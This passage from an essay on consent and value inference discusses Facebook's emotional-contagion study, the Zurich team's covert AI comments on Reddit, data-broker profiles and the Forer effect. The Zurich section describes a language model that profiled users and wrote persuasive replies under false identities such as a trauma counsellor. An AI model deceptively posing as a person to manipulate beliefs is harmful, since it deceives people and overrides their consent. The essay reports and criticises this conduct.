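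The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. At most, they had consented to having their data collected and analysed. They had no way of knowing that Facebook might try to alter their emotions, so they couldn't have authorized it. Facebook didn't debrief the participants or offer to remove their data. After a public outcry, the journal published an editorial expression of concern, which noted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the federal rules on human research. The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society's *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society* describes a wider mismatch between such research and the existing ethics rules.

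General consent would probably not have spoiled this experiment. Facebook could have asked for volunteers and told them that it would vary their feeds for research at some point during the year. Hardly anyone would have monitored their own wording for a whole year. The volunteers might have differed from other users, but Facebook could still have compared randomly chosen groups of volunteers.

#### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

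Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Some accounts used false identities, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For one set of replies, a language model first read the recipient's posting history and inferred their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers' instructions to the model falsely stated that these users had given informed consent.

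With these personalised replies, the researchers did all four things that Daniel's app could do. They collected people's posts, inferred personal traits from them, chose arguments to suit those traits and tried to change people's minds. The forum's users had, in a sense, asked to have their minds changed, but by other people and under rules that banned undisclosed AI comments, so they had agreed to something quite different.

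The researchers argued that the experiment wouldn't have been realistic if people had known about it. They told the forum's moderators only after it ended, and the moderators told everyone else in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the results.

Realism was a legitimate concern, but the Zurich team had other ways to study the question. OpenAI had already paid evaluators to compare its models' replies with human replies to posts from the same forum, without posting anything there. That test was less realistic because the evaluators hadn't stated the opinions themselves. The Zurich team could have made its study more realistic than OpenAI's by recruiting forum members who agreed that some of the replies they received over the next few months might come from an AI.

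The profiling also seems to have achieved very little. According to the team's draft, personalised replies changed people's minds 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies written without a profile. An ethics board could reasonably have asked for a test on volunteers before anyone inferred strangers' politics and ethnicity.

Debriefing can't fully repair experiments like these. It can correct a false belief about who wrote a comment and let people remove their data, but it may not remove the influence. Telling people about a writing assistant's bias right after they had used it didn't reverse the shift in their opinions. People who learn about a study afterwards can forgive it or object to it, but it is too late for them to refuse to take part.

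### Asking people whether they endorse their profile

A company could instead let people behave normally, show them what it has inferred and ask whether they agree. Some Americans can now at least see what has been inferred about them. The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) describes a Consumer Reports project in which people used new state laws to request their files from Acxiom, a large data broker. The files contained predictions in more than 3,000 categories, including alcohol use and the likelihood, on a scale from 1 to 100, that the person was looking to buy a Tesla Cybertruck.

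Tracey Reed received a 58-page file from Acxiom and said that much of it was wrong. One complaint can't establish how accurate Acxiom is in general, but it does show that people can spot mistakes once they see their files. Few people would check 3,000 predictions, so a useful profile would have to show the handful that most affect what someone sees or pays.

"Is this you?" is also too vague a question, because it combines at least three:

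- Is the inference true?
- Is it something you want to be true of you?
- May we use it?

Daniel might answer yes, no and no. He is losing his faith, he wishes he weren't, and he doesn't want an app to act on it. If the app offered only a single "Agree" button, it could treat his honest answer about accuracy as permission to recommend books he would rather avoid.

People may also accept statements that reveal very little about them. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students personality descriptions that they thought were individual. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the descriptions' accuracy at about 4.3 on average, although Forer had given them all the same text. Users would probably also accept "You value honesty but try not to hurt people" on a profile page, because it fits most people.

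When a company asks people to confirm what its system inferred about their values, it could mix in statements from randomly chosen strangers' profiles. If people endorse 80% of the statements about themselves and 65% of the strangers' statements, most of their agreement isn't evidence that the system inferred their values correctly. Specific claims, such as "You would rather read about local politics than national politics", are easier to reject, so people's acceptance of them is stronger evidence.

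Showing someone a profile can influence them too. A person who has never thought much about whether they are ambitious may start to believe they are because an app said so. It would help to ask people about their values before showing them the inference and then compare the two. Showing the profile also carries a practical risk, since Daniel's wife might pick up the tablet and see the page.

The company has already drawn the inference by the time Daniel sees the profile, so his consent comes too late to authorize it. He can still decide whether the company keeps the inference and how it is used. For sensitive subjects, the company should therefore ask before estimating anything, and ask everyone the same question so that the question doesn't reveal a suspicion. For something like a taste for crime novels, it seems reasonable to guess first and let people correct the guess.
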